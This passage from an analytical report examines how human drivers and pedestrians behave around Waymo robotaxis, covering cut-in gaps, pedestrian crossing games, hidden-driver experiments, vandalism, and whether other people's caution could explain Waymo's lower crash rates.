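The counts do not show how often drivers cut in front of each kind of car. There were 706 cut-ins in front of Waymos and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars, but each clip has one Waymo and often many human-driven cars. If each clip had five human-driven cars that others could cut in front of, a Waymo would get more cut-ins than a typical human driver. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that Waymos offer fewer opportunities because they leave a larger gap to the car ahead, but a larger gap would normally make it easier to cut in. The number of cut-ins per mile matters as much to a safety record as how close they are.

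### More short gaps, but fewer very short ones

A larger share of cut-ins left less than 10 meters in front of a Waymo than in front of a human-driven car, but a smaller share left less than 5 meters. Drivers left between 5 and 10 meters in 58.9% of cut-ins in front of a Waymo, compared with 37.4% in front of a human-driven car.

Whether that mix is more dangerous depends on how steeply risk rises as the gap shrinks. Suppose a cut-in with more than 10 meters of room carries 1 unit of risk and one with 5 to 10 meters carries 3. If a gap under 5 meters carries 6 units, the average cut-in is about 7% riskier in front of a Waymo than in front of a human. If a gap under 5 meters carries 20 units, the average risk is about 13% lower for the Waymo. The two averages are equal at around 9 units. These weights are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for this dataset, so the shorter median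 alone does not show that other drivers make Waymo's crash record look worse.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that very short gaps are rarer in front of the Waymo because it reliably brakes and quickly opens up more room. Speed could also explain the difference. Drivers cut in front of human-driven cars at lower speeds, and people in slow traffic often squeeze into spaces they would never accept at 50 km/h. The comparison at similar speeds could help settle this, but it gives only median gaps, not the share under 5 meters.

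### Exploiting the car or judging its brakes correctly

Alhuraish and colleagues think drivers may be exploiting the Waymo or may have learned to trust its brakes. To support the exploitation explanation, they cite a game-theoretic argument that if a car always yields, other drivers do best by taking the gap. They also cite the merging cars' larger speed advantage, which they interpret as drivers closing in on the Waymo and expecting it to make room.

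That last argument does not work, because the merging car is in front. If it is also faster, it is pulling away. In 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of a Waymo, the merging car was no slower than the Waymo, so the gap was not closing at entry. (Alhuraish and colleagues write at one point that the Waymo was at least as fast in these cases, but their reported speed differences and their charts show the opposite.)

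The speed advantage makes the short gaps less alarming. At the median figures, a gap in front of a Waymo grows by about 1.9 meters per second, and one in front of a human-driven car by about 1.1. If all the cars held their speed, the two gaps would be equal, at about 12 meters, after 2.3 seconds. Combining medians is rough, but it suggests that much of the difference disappears within a few seconds. The slowing afterwards was also gentle, at 2.4 km/h over 2 seconds, far less than in emergency braking.

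The gap was closing in only 61 of the 706 cases. In those, the median time to collision (how long the cars would take to touch if neither changed speed) was 10.2 seconds. It was 8.3 seconds when drivers cut in front of human-driven cars, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A short gap is much more dangerous if the merging driver brakes after entering. Alhuraish and colleagues replay one such case, in which a car crossed 7.6 meters ahead of a Waymo and then slowed. The gap shrank to 5 meters and the time to collision fell to 1.1 seconds before the Waymo's braking restored some margin. They call the case representative. Its gap at entry is typical, but the Waymo was already closing on the other car at that point, which happened in fewer than one in eleven cases.

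Neither explanation can be tested without knowing what the merging drivers noticed or expected, because a driver exploiting the Waymo, a driver who trusts its brakes, and a driver who never saw its sensors can all follow the same path.

### Two measurements that do not add up

Alhuraish and colleagues also report the smallest distance between the cars during each lane change, with a median of 12.10 meters for Waymos and 13.21 for human-driven cars. Both medians are several meters larger than the median gaps at entry. That cannot be right by their definitions, because the lane change includes the moment of entry, so the smallest distance can never exceed the gap at entry.

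One possible cause is that the software measured one quantity between bumpers and the other between the centers of the cars, which would add roughly a car's length. Whatever the cause, the error matters because the difference between Waymos and other targets is only 2 meters. If the software handled vehicle lengths differently for the two groups, it could create or hide a difference of that size. The difference is even smaller on the minimum-distance measure, at 1.1 meters.

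The recorded lane changes were also oddly short. The median was 0.60 seconds in both groups, and the software discarded anything under 0.5 seconds, so about half took between 0.5 and 0.6 seconds. The replayed example took 2.5 seconds. Some of the shortest could be cars drifting within their lane or small tracking errors.

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, used a stricter method on the same dataset. They assigned each car to a mapped lane, dropped lane changes inside intersections or during turns, and kept only those with a visible car both ahead and behind in the new lane. That left 7,636 lane changes, including some by Waymos. Repeating the gap comparison on those lane changes would be a useful check.

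### Different roads, different gaps on offer

Cut-ins in front of Waymos were concentrated at highway speeds, while those in front of human drivers covered a broader range of city driving. Matching on speed reduced the difference in median gaps only from 1.99 to 1.74 meters, so speed alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But the matching used a wide range, 40 to 65 km/h, and considered only the speed of the car behind. It may therefore have compared cut-ins on city streets with cut-ins on highway ramps, since traffic can move at 50 km/h on both.

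The recordings also show only the gaps drivers took, not the ones they turned down. Suppose drivers take 20% of 7-meter gaps and 60% of 12-meter gaps, whether the car behind the gap is a Waymo or human-driven. If there are 100 gaps of each length in front of human-driven cars, 25% of the cut-ins there will be short ones. If there are 200 short gaps and 100 long ones in front of Waymos, 40% will be short, even though drivers treat both kinds of car the same. The Dutch and Delft experiments avoided this problem by controlling the gaps. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge a version of it when they note that a Waymo's larger distance to the car ahead may make room for cut-ins that would be physically impossible in front of a human driver.

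Ettinger and colleagues selected Waymo's clips by searching a much larger collection for interesting events, including lane changes, merges, close encounters and high accelerations, so the dataset is a poor guide to how common these events are. This selection may also distort the comparison between the Waymo and other cars, if a close cut-in in front of the Waymo was often the reason for choosing a clip while most cut-ins between other cars just happened to be in view.

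The clips are also old. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, point out that Waymo has added maps and sensor data since 2021 but no new driving. They compared the clips with driverless taxis they had filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in January 2023. The dataset had too few short headways and sharp decelerations, partly, they suspect, because Waymo's processing smooths the tracks. In the seven cases where a taxi pulled away behind a human-driven car at a green light, it followed after about 2 seconds, sooner than any Waymo in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues cannot tell how much of the difference comes from newer software, the city or the processing. If today's cars leave less room, the gaps in these clips may not describe how people treat them now.

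### Who was driving the Waymo?

The most serious problem is that a person was driving some of these Waymos. Waymo explains in its *FAQ* that its open dataset mixes manual and autonomous driving without labeling which is which, and warns that the data are therefore unsuitable for conclusions about the behavior or performance of any real vehicle. Alhuraish and colleagues treat every Waymo as autonomous, and Rahmani and colleagues, who used the same dataset to study intersections, also list it as autonomous.

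Other drivers see the same sensors whether a person or the software is driving the Waymo, so a label effect could be present in all the clips, while an effect of the software's driving could appear only in the autonomous ones. If the software's driving caused the whole difference, and a person was driving the Waymo in half of the cut-ins, the software's effect would be roughly twice the measured one.

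### Following distances point both ways

Research on how closely people follow automated cars has similar difficulties, and its results depend on speed. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) reports that Wen and colleagues (2022) found in Waymo's data that drivers stayed 2.23 seconds behind a Waymo and 2.38 seconds behind a human-driven car. At 45 km/h, the difference is about 2 meters.

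In *Sharing the Road*, Huang, Wen and colleagues used Waymo's data to compare 229 cases of drivers following a Waymo with 1,246 cases of drivers following another human driver. Drivers followed the Waymo more closely when it was going slower than 42 km/h and less closely when it was going faster than 103 km/h. Between those speeds, there was no significant difference. Drivers who passed a Waymo also kept 0.78 meters further to the side than those who passed a human, though this is based on only 63 passes. An average over all speeds could suggest that drivers exploit Waymos, are cautious around them or don't react to them, depending on how much highway driving the sample contained.

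Shorter following distances need not involve any belief about AI. *Beyond behavioural change* examined recordings from Lyft's automated cars and found three other contributors. The cars being followed differed in their traffic situations, in how much they varied their speed, and in their general driving characteristics. The first difference is not a reaction to the automated car. The other two are conduct effects, since anyone can follow a steady car more closely without knowing what is driving it.

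The American field test described earlier, *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, also supports the conduct explanation, because its automated car looked ordinary. Alhuraish and colleagues nevertheless cite it alongside the Waymo research. Reddy and colleagues describe a later analysis of the same data, in which drivers' speed varied about 19% less behind the automated car.

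A simulator experiment by Reddy and colleagues points to appearance instead. In it, 47 drivers first drove among cars with either an automated or a human driving style, then followed a car that looked either automated or ordinary. Drivers stopped about 1.5 meters closer to the car when it looked automated, and driving style had no significant effect. But the car they followed used the same speed patterns in every condition, so driving style could affect them only through what they remembered from the earlier drive. The experiment was therefore more likely to detect an effect of appearance than one of driving style.

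More automated traffic can also lead drivers to leave larger gaps. In the simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), raising the proportion of automated trucks cut the share of time drivers spent following at short gaps from 28.5% to 18.1%. Stable differences between individual drivers were larger than any effect of the trucks.

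### Reactions to different driving styles

Comparing two easily recognized fleets gives some evidence about whether an automated car's driving style affects how closely people cut in front of it. Rahmani and colleagues calculated how hard an automated car would have to brake to avoid a human driver who crossed an intersection ahead of it. The average was 0.39 m/s² for Waymos and 0.65 m/s² for Lyft's cars. They conclude that human drivers bullied the Lyft cars more, probably because Waymos drove more like humans. Both figures describe mild braking. The fleets also operated in different places, so driving style is only one possible cause of the difference.

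*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) varied the driving style directly. Fifty people in a virtual-reality simulator met automated cars that always yielded, never yielded, or decided whether to yield in a way learned from human drivers. At a junction where nobody clearly had priority, people accelerated early when the car yielded and held back when it didn't. They went first in 36 of 49 trials with the car that always yielded, 30 of 50 with the humanlike one, and 3 of 50 with the one that never yielded. Part of this difference is automatic, since a car that stops lets the other go first, but it shows how software can change the mix of encounters a car has while its label stays the same.

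Something similar may happen when people cut in front of Waymos. Chung and colleagues sorted drivers into "cooperative" and "defective" groups by how they moved during lane changes. They found that automated cars were cooperative more often than human-driven ones, including when another car moved in ahead of them. They present this as a demonstration of a method and draw no conclusions about real traffic, because Waymo's dataset contains inaccuracies.

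### What natural traffic can establish

Recordings of natural traffic can measure the encounters a fleet actually has, which no simulator can. How often short gaps occur matters more than what causes them to an engineer who needs to know how much room a Waymo usually gets, or to a city that wants to know how safe a service is now. An accurate answer would need a random sample of driving, the number of cut-ins per mile and a count of the gaps drivers passed up. It would still describe only exposure to risk, and [crash rates](#) require separate evidence.

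To predict what would happen if Waymos became harder to recognize, researchers need to know whether other drivers are reacting to how the cars look or how they drive. Waymo may already have useful data, because its cars have the same sensors and paint in manual mode as when they drive themselves. If the company released the driving mode of each clip, researchers could compare cut-ins in front of human-driven and self-driving Waymos of the same model on the same roads. A difference between the two groups would suggest that drivers react to how the car drives. If drivers left equally short gaps in both groups, but longer ones in front of ordinary cars in the same traffic, the car's appearance would be the more likely explanation.

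## Pedestrians, obstruction and attacks around driverless cars

A driver who misjudges a gap in front of a Waymo will probably dent a bumper, but a pedestrian who makes the same mistake could die. Fear of being hit keeps many pedestrians from stepping in front of cars, so they could behave very differently around a car they trust to stop.

### The crosswalk game

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, used the game of chicken to predict what pedestrians will do. In the game, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. In the crosswalk version, the pedestrian can step out or wait, and the car can stop or keep going.

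The payoffs below are invented and measured in seconds. A side that waits loses 10 seconds, and a collision is as bad for each side as losing a million seconds. The pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0 / −10 | −1,000,000 / −1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −10 / −10 | −10 / 0 |

The pedestrian does best to step out if she is sure the car will stop, since she avoids a 10-second wait, and to wait if she is sure it will keep going. Usually she is sure of neither. If q is the chance that the car fails to stop, she loses q × 1,000,000 seconds on average by stepping out. That is less than the 10 seconds she loses by waiting only if q is below 1 in 100,000.

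Suppose a pedestrian treats being hit by a car as equal to losing a million seconds, and human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 10,000 because they are drunk, distracted or reckless. Her expected loss from stepping out is then 100 seconds, more than she would lose by waiting, so she waits. If a driverless car fails to stop only 1 time in a million, her expected loss is 1 second, so she crosses. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* reports that in Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian likewise yielded to the conventional car and crossed ahead of the self-driving one.

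The driverless car in this example is 100 times as reliable as the human driver. But if people stepped out in front of it 100 times as often, it would hit as many people as the human driver does, and its safety record would be no better.

### When the game stops working

Yvkoff (2016), in *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, reports Millard-Ball's point that pedestrians may keep waiting if they cannot tell which cars are driverless. With the numbers above, stepping out is worth the risk for someone who can't tell only if driverless cars make up more than about 91% of traffic, because even a few human drivers make it too dangerous. Recognizability therefore matters most while driverless cars are a minority, when regulators are also using the cars' early records to decide whether to allow more of them.

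A pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car also has to be right that it will stop. Millard-Ball's prediction applies only where the car has enough distance to brake. At 40 km/h, a car braking hard (at 7 m/s²) needs about 9 meters to stop, even if it reacts instantly. Someone who has seen driverless cars stop many times may forget this limit and step out 5 meters in front of one, and no software could then prevent the crash.

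Finally, the game has no penalty for stepping out. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a scenario in which cities penalize it with jaywalking tickets and rules that make the pedestrian liable for a crash. In the example, stepping out in front of a driverless car saves 9 seconds on average. A fine worth ten hours of the pedestrian's time would cancel out that saving if police caught 1 jaywalker in 4,000.

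*Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* linked a pedestrian simulator to a driving simulator to study 32 pairs of people. Behavior varied widely between pairs and did not match the equilibrium predicted by a standard game-theoretic model. Such a model is better at predicting the direction in which a belief changes people's behavior than the size of the change.

In a survey of 493 people in Australia, *Wait or cross?* (2026) found that respondents were more willing to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones, and thought such crossings were less dangerous. *Perceptions of, and behaviours around, driverless vehicles* (Hulse, Xie and Galea, 2018) surveyed 916 members of the British public. Respondents rated automated vehicles as less risky than ordinary cars when they imagined being pedestrians, but more risky when they imagined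 being passengers. Both surveys recorded opinions, and most respondents had probably never encountered an automated vehicle.

### Drivers dressed as car seats

A group that included the design researcher Wendy Ju hid a driver inside a car seat costume to see what pedestrians do when a car looks empty. *Ghost Driver*, by Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, describes the first test, on Stanford's campus in 2015. The driver looked out through black see-through fabric and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The car had sensors on its roof and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car".

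The researchers filmed 67 people meeting the car, 49 at a crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle popular with cyclists. Of the 30 they interviewed, 24 had noticed there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself. Only 2 of the 67 clearly avoided going in front of it. With so few cases, the true share of people who would do so could be from under 1% to about 10%.

Both of those people met the car on the second day, when its hidden driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly moved forward again just as people were about to cross. They looked for a driver to sort out the confusion, then walked around the car. Their caution was at least partly a response to how the car was driven, although the seemingly empty seat may have increased it by leaving them nobody to signal to.

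The test gives little evidence about whether pedestrians exploit driverless cars, because those at the crosswalk had the right of way and would have expected a human driver to stop too. The researchers also did not run the same car with a visible driver. One person who disliked the car creeping forward said of a human driver doing the same, "I'd have a really negative reaction". If people forgive a machine for driving that they would resent in a person, they may also report fewer near misses with it.

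The group kept its tests secret because telling people about them had tainted the results, according to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public's Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*. People who knew about a test expected something special, so they would be more likely to notice the empty seat, and they might also assume that researchers had made the car safe. The Dutch field test and the London simulator study described earlier had this weakness because participants saw pictures of the cars beforehand. Interviews in secret tests can also be biased, because researchers can interview only the passersby who agree to stop, and those may be the people who liked the car.

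The group later took the costume abroad, partly because people in the San Francisco Bay Area were used to seeing automated cars. In Mexico City, some pedestrians nudged their friends toward the car or walked directly in front of it. In the more rural Colima, people were more likely to let it go first. The Drive also reports that people in some places crossed much more slowly when they suspected the car was automated.

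Li, Currano and colleagues (2020) observed 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands for *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* and found that they changed their behavior around the hidden-driver car. Groups looked at it for longer than lone pedestrians did, but the reverse was true for a normal car. Some pedestrians told the researchers they were afraid of the hidden-driver car. In a second study, 101 people watched such cars in online videos, and fewer of them believed that the car was driving itself. The only significant predictor of that belief was noticing that there was no driver. This adds to the doubt about the Maryland highway study, whose driver was in plain view.

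Some people don't react even when a car appears to have no driver. In *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), a car with a hidden driver stopped at a crosswalk in real traffic. Every pedestrian crossed with little hesitation, and most paid little attention to how the car looked. Across these tests, people were indifferent, playful or wary depending on the place, so a company should be careful about using a safety record from one city to predict its record in another.

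### Slow pods on a London path

Hulse and colleagues also watched 330 people around the GATEway project's small automated pods, real vehicles that traveled through Greenwich at under 10 mph. Of the 66 people who crossed a pod's path, 32 crossed in front of it, 27 crossed behind it and 7 waited.

Hulse and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis that people would expect the pods to yield. The support is weak because nobody recorded how people crossed in front of human-driven vehicles there, and people can easily cross ahead of a slow pod. But 17 of the 32 people who crossed in front of a pod did so when it was less than 10 meters away, and a pod covered about 10 meters in the time a pedestrian needed to cross its lane. Those 17 were relying on the pod to slow down or on themselves to hurry.

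When the pods mentioned earlier passed, 93% of people kept or moved to one side. In an earlier British study of a different shared space, 72% of pedestrians at first gave way to ordinary traffic. The sites are too different for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that people bullied the pods. When a pod approached from behind, about a quarter of people stayed where they were, probably because they hadn't noticed it.

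Two men delayed a pod. One stayed in front as it slowed and tried to go around him, then made a hostile gesture and shouted at it. The other pressed his face against the door, apparently out of delight, and stopped it completely. A log of the pods' speed would show two similar delays, although only the first man was hostile.

### Making the car less predictable

If people step out because they are sure a car will stop, one response is to make them less sure. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this with a real car. As the car and a pedestrian approached the same point, the car repeatedly chose between full speed and half speed. In the underlying game, each side becomes more likely to give way as the two get closer, but yielding never becomes certain. The threat of a car passing uncomfortably close may be enough to discourage people, even without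 the threat of a collision.

The researchers had 27 people make 20 crossings each. For safety, the car could not exceed 0.2 meters per second, and participants had to walk in tiny steps. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of the recorded moments of conflict. But the researchers started the car closer after a pedestrian went first and farther away after the car did. This pushes the results toward an even split, so the 57% is a poor measure of how bold people were.

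The model fitted the pedestrians' behavior best when it treated a collision as equivalent to losing only 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect a real one to be equivalent to losing millions. A person in the car could stop it by releasing a switch, and did so three times in the 540 crossings. All three times, the pedestrian admitted to deliberately testing that person and said that they would not have been so aggressive without the switch. These pedestrians took more risks because they were confident that the car would stop, as Millard-Ball's game predicts.

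Telling people what the car will do can have a similar effect. In *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023), a yellow signal meant that the car had detected the pedestrian and would stop if she stepped out. People who saw it stepped out immediately. When the researchers added a blue signal for groups of cars that would not stop, people waited longer at the curb and in the middle of the road. Pedestrians may feel reassured by a signal that the car will yield, but they also learn from it when they can take advantage of the car.

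These results suggest that people would grow bolder as they learned that driverless cars stop, but they do not show this change happening over time. Soni and Fox's participants finished their 20 crossings in well under an hour. To show that pedestrians in a neighborhood change their behavior, researchers would need to observe the same crossings repeatedly over months, with human-driven cars for comparison.

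Companies have a reason to act before that evidence arrives, because a car that always gives way makes slow progress. Waymo said in 2025 that it had been making its cars more assertive to cope with busy streets. This could make their safety record better or worse. Suppose people step out in front of a passive car 10,000 times per million encounters, and it hits 1 in 100,000 of those who do, or 0.1 people per million encounters. If people step out in front of a more assertive car only 2,000 times, but it hits 1 in 10,000 of them, it hits 0.2 people per million encounters. Assertive driving reduces the number of people hit only if it cuts how often people step out by a larger factor than it raises the risk to those who still do.

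The transition from passive to assertive software could cause more collisions than either does once pedestrians have adapted to it. If the software changes overnight and people keep stepping out 10,000 times per million encounters, the assertive car hits 1 person, ten times as many as before. The same problem would arise if pedestrians learned their habits from one company's passive cars and then met another company's assertive ones.

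### Blocking and attacking robotaxis

An assertive car may deter someone in a hurry, but it still has to stop for a person who stands in front of it. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) describes people in San Francisco placing traffic cones on driverless cars to stop them, or stepping in front of the cars to test them and interfere with their operation.

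To understand why residents resisted the cars, Nordhoff analyzed 325 comments sent to a California regulator between February 2020 and August 2023. Commenters complained that the cars stopped suddenly and blocked emergency vehicles, and they objected to surveillance and lost jobs. People who write to a regulator are not typical residents, and Nordhoff does not show that the commenters were the people blocking cars. But the complaints suggest that some apparent hostility toward machines is a response to how these cars drove. Better driving might reduce that hostility, but it would not resolve objections to job losses.

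Some attacks have been much more destructive than placing cones on cars. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed a Waymo and set it on fire, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that a bystander filmed an attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood on July 11, 2026, and that police arrested a man afterward.

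Police in Denver believe that one man has egged Waymo cars at least 30 times since the service began there in September 2026, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. They were not sure they could charge him with a crime. One arrest might end all of these attacks, so an analyst who treated them as 30 independent events in about three months would badly overstate how much they reveal about Denver's attitude to the cars.

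*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that vandalism of a Waymo in San Francisco had left its passenger helpless and in danger. A human taxi driver might back away or find another way out. If a driverless car will not move while someone stands close to it, its caution protects the attacker from injury but also keeps the passenger there.

### What reaches a crash database

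A crash database counts collisions, so it can miss most of this behavior. The table shows what a database limited to collisions would probably contain, though rules differ, especially on whether a person striking a car counts as a collision.

| Event | Likely trace in crash data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steps out and the car stops in time | None | The near miss |
| The car stops for someone and the vehicle behind hits it | A rear-end crash | Often the pedestrian, who may have walked away |
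| People block the car or put a cone on it | None | The delay and any stranded passenger |
| Someone eggs, kicks or smashes the car | Usually none | The damage and any threat to a passenger |
| Someone sets the car on fire | Usually none, unless it also hit something | The loss of the car |
| A driver swerves around a blocked car and hits a third vehicle | A crash between two other vehicles | The blocked car's part in it |

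Police files, repair bills and passenger complaints would capture some of the missing events. The public learned of the Denver eggings, for instance, from a police report that a newspaper obtained. But these records rarely include comparable counts for human-driven taxis, so they cannot show how much of the hostility is due to the cars being driverless.

The usual measure, crashes per million miles, also doesn't reflect obstruction. A car that protesters block for an hour adds no crashes and no miles, so the rate doesn't change. Blockages per hour of service would be a better measure, because a blocked car still accumulates hours.

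Hostility can lower a company's crash rate if the company stops operating where it occurs. Waymo suspended service in downtown Los Angeles during the June 2025 protests. Yvkoff suggests that self-driving cars might also drop passengers on quieter streets to avoid aggressive pedestrians. Those passengers would have to walk the last few blocks. Either change removes difficult encounters, so the crash rate could fall even if the software does not improve.

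## What the Waymo crash record shows about other drivers

Cutting in close, jaywalking and blocking cars affect a crash rate only if they change the number of crashes. Waymo's driverless cars have now driven enough miles to put limits on how much other people's reactions could have changed the cars' crash rate.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the insurance industry's IIHS, found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Both rates exclude freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human.

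| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo did about a third of its driving in San Francisco, where the human crash rate was lowest, while human drivers did only 12% of theirs there. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's miles corrects for this difference and changes the comparison little. After this correction, Waymo's crash rate is 67% lower than the human rate.

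The gap between Waymo and human crash rates was widest when the Waymo was the car behind. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead twice, which is 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, 40% less often than they hit human-driven vehicles. Both counts are small, so the estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 98% fewer crashes for the first figure, and from 65% fewer to 3% more for the second.

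### Judging a crash as if the car were ordinary

Companies and private drivers report crashes under different rules. The federal order requiring companies to report automated cars' crashes originally covered any physical contact. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), still requires companies to act on news reports, customer complaints and lawsuits, even if unverified. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day. Private drivers often don't report crashes, sometimes to protect their insurance premiums, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

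To make crash counts for automated cars and human drivers comparable, Teoh and colleagues read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from all operators. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its sides. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements. They always counted a crash in which an airbag deployed, but did not count one merely because someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and included both groups.

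A light bump can break a sensor, which makes the damage expensive and may leave the car unable to drive itself. The company name also makes the car recognizable, and as the first section explained, people may be more likely to report a minor crash with a recognizable robotaxi than the same crash with a stranger's sedan.

Researchers cannot fully remove this effect by imagining an account without the company's name, because the company still wrote the account. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test to federal crash reports. Changing only the company's name changed the model's answer in 14% of test cases. Other irrelevant edits changed it about as often, so the model seems to have been generally inconsistent rather than biased for or against particular companies.

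The result depends heavily on which crashes count. Teoh and colleagues' sample included 372 crashes of driverless Waymos, and the choice among them could make Waymo look far safer than human drivers or much more dangerous:

| Which driverless Waymo crashes count | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
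| Those with police involvement (estimate) | about 83 | 1.66 | 59% lower |
| All reported to NHTSA | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The estimate in the third row uses a check that Teoh and colleagues ran on their coding of which crashes were reportable. Federal reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had coded as not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. They took this to mean that they had probably counted too many crashes. But those percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement among all 736, more than the 159 they counted. The table applies the same percentages to Waymo's driverless crashes. Recognition may have raised the resulting estimate too, if people are quicker to call the police about a robotaxi.

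Coding errors alone would explain Waymo's lower rate only if 139 (45%) of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes that the researchers excluded should have been included. That seems unlikely, although errors could explain part of the difference.

### How much of the gap caution could explain

Suppose Waymo's software is no safer than a human driver, and its record looks good only because people take more care around its cars. Without that care, its crash rate would be 4.06 per million miles instead of 1.28. Other people's care would therefore have to cut its crashes by a factor of

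4.06 / 1.28 ≈ 3.2

In San Francisco, which had the smallest gap among the cities with more than two crashes, the factor would be 2.40 / 1.56, or about 1.5.

These are the smallest factors that would work, because they assume that every Waymo crash depends on how careful other people are. If only a share s of its recorded crashes does, care would have to cut crashes of that kind by a factor of

1 + (3.17 − 1) / s

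If s is one half, the factor rises to 5.3 overall and 2.1 in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. If only those 54 depended on other people's care, the overall factor would be 3.6.

The confidence interval for the overall crash rate puts the minimum factor between 2.5 and 4. San Francisco had only 25 crashes, so its factor could be from just over 1 to about 2.3.

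Most of the reactions researchers have measured are too small to produce a factor of 3.2, or go in the wrong direction. At the end of the Maryland study's confidence interval where drivers were most cautious, signs on the car reduced cut-ins by nearly a fifth, a factor of about 1.2. In the Delft simulator, drivers were about half as likely to take a 5-second gap in front of a recognizable automated car, but only when such cars had been driving assertively. Drivers in the Dutch field test and around Waymo's cars left less room in front of the automated car, which would tend to raise its crash rate.

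The road experiments make a factor of 3.2 implausible but don't rule it out, because crash risk can change more sharply than the gaps do. A factor of 1.5 is easier to believe. In the first section's invented example, halving the share of close encounters was enough to cut harm by that much.

Caution around Waymo's cars could also explain part of the gap. If it cut Waymo's crash rate by a factor of 1.2, the rate without it would be about 1.54 per million miles, still 62% below the human rate, but Waymo's advantage in San Francisco would shrink from 35% to 22%. If people instead exploited the cars, and this raised Waymo's crash rate by the same factor, its overall rate without that effect would be 74% below the human rate.

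The San Francisco comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage for a reason unrelated to caution. Teoh and colleagues' human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, where streets are denser. Waymo's own comparison uses a human rate of 6.71, adjusted for where in the city its cars drive and for unreported injury crashes. Some of the fivefold difference comes from the underreporting adjustment, but much of it probably comes from the choice of streets, which matters more in San Francisco than any human reaction measured so far.

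### Newer results by type of crash

Waymo's latest results cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less common. If other drivers' caution around Waymo cars explained the whole difference in injury crashes, it would have to cut them by a factor of 5.6.

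The breakdown by crash type is more useful, because other people's behavior matters more in some crashes than in others. The table shows Waymo's estimate of how many injury crashes human drivers would have over the same distance. The last column shows the factor by which other people's care would have to reduce each type of crash to explain the whole difference between Waymo's record and that estimate.

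| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% | 1.9 |
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | 27 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% | 5.7 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | 13 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | 7.2 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | 36 |

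Other people's caution can do little to prevent single-vehicle crashes, such as leaving the road or hitting a pole, because usually no one else is involved. If caution were the main reason for Waymo's good record, these crashes should show little improvement, but they show the largest of any crash type. Teoh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their smaller sample, with one crash into a fixed object where human drivers would have had six or seven.

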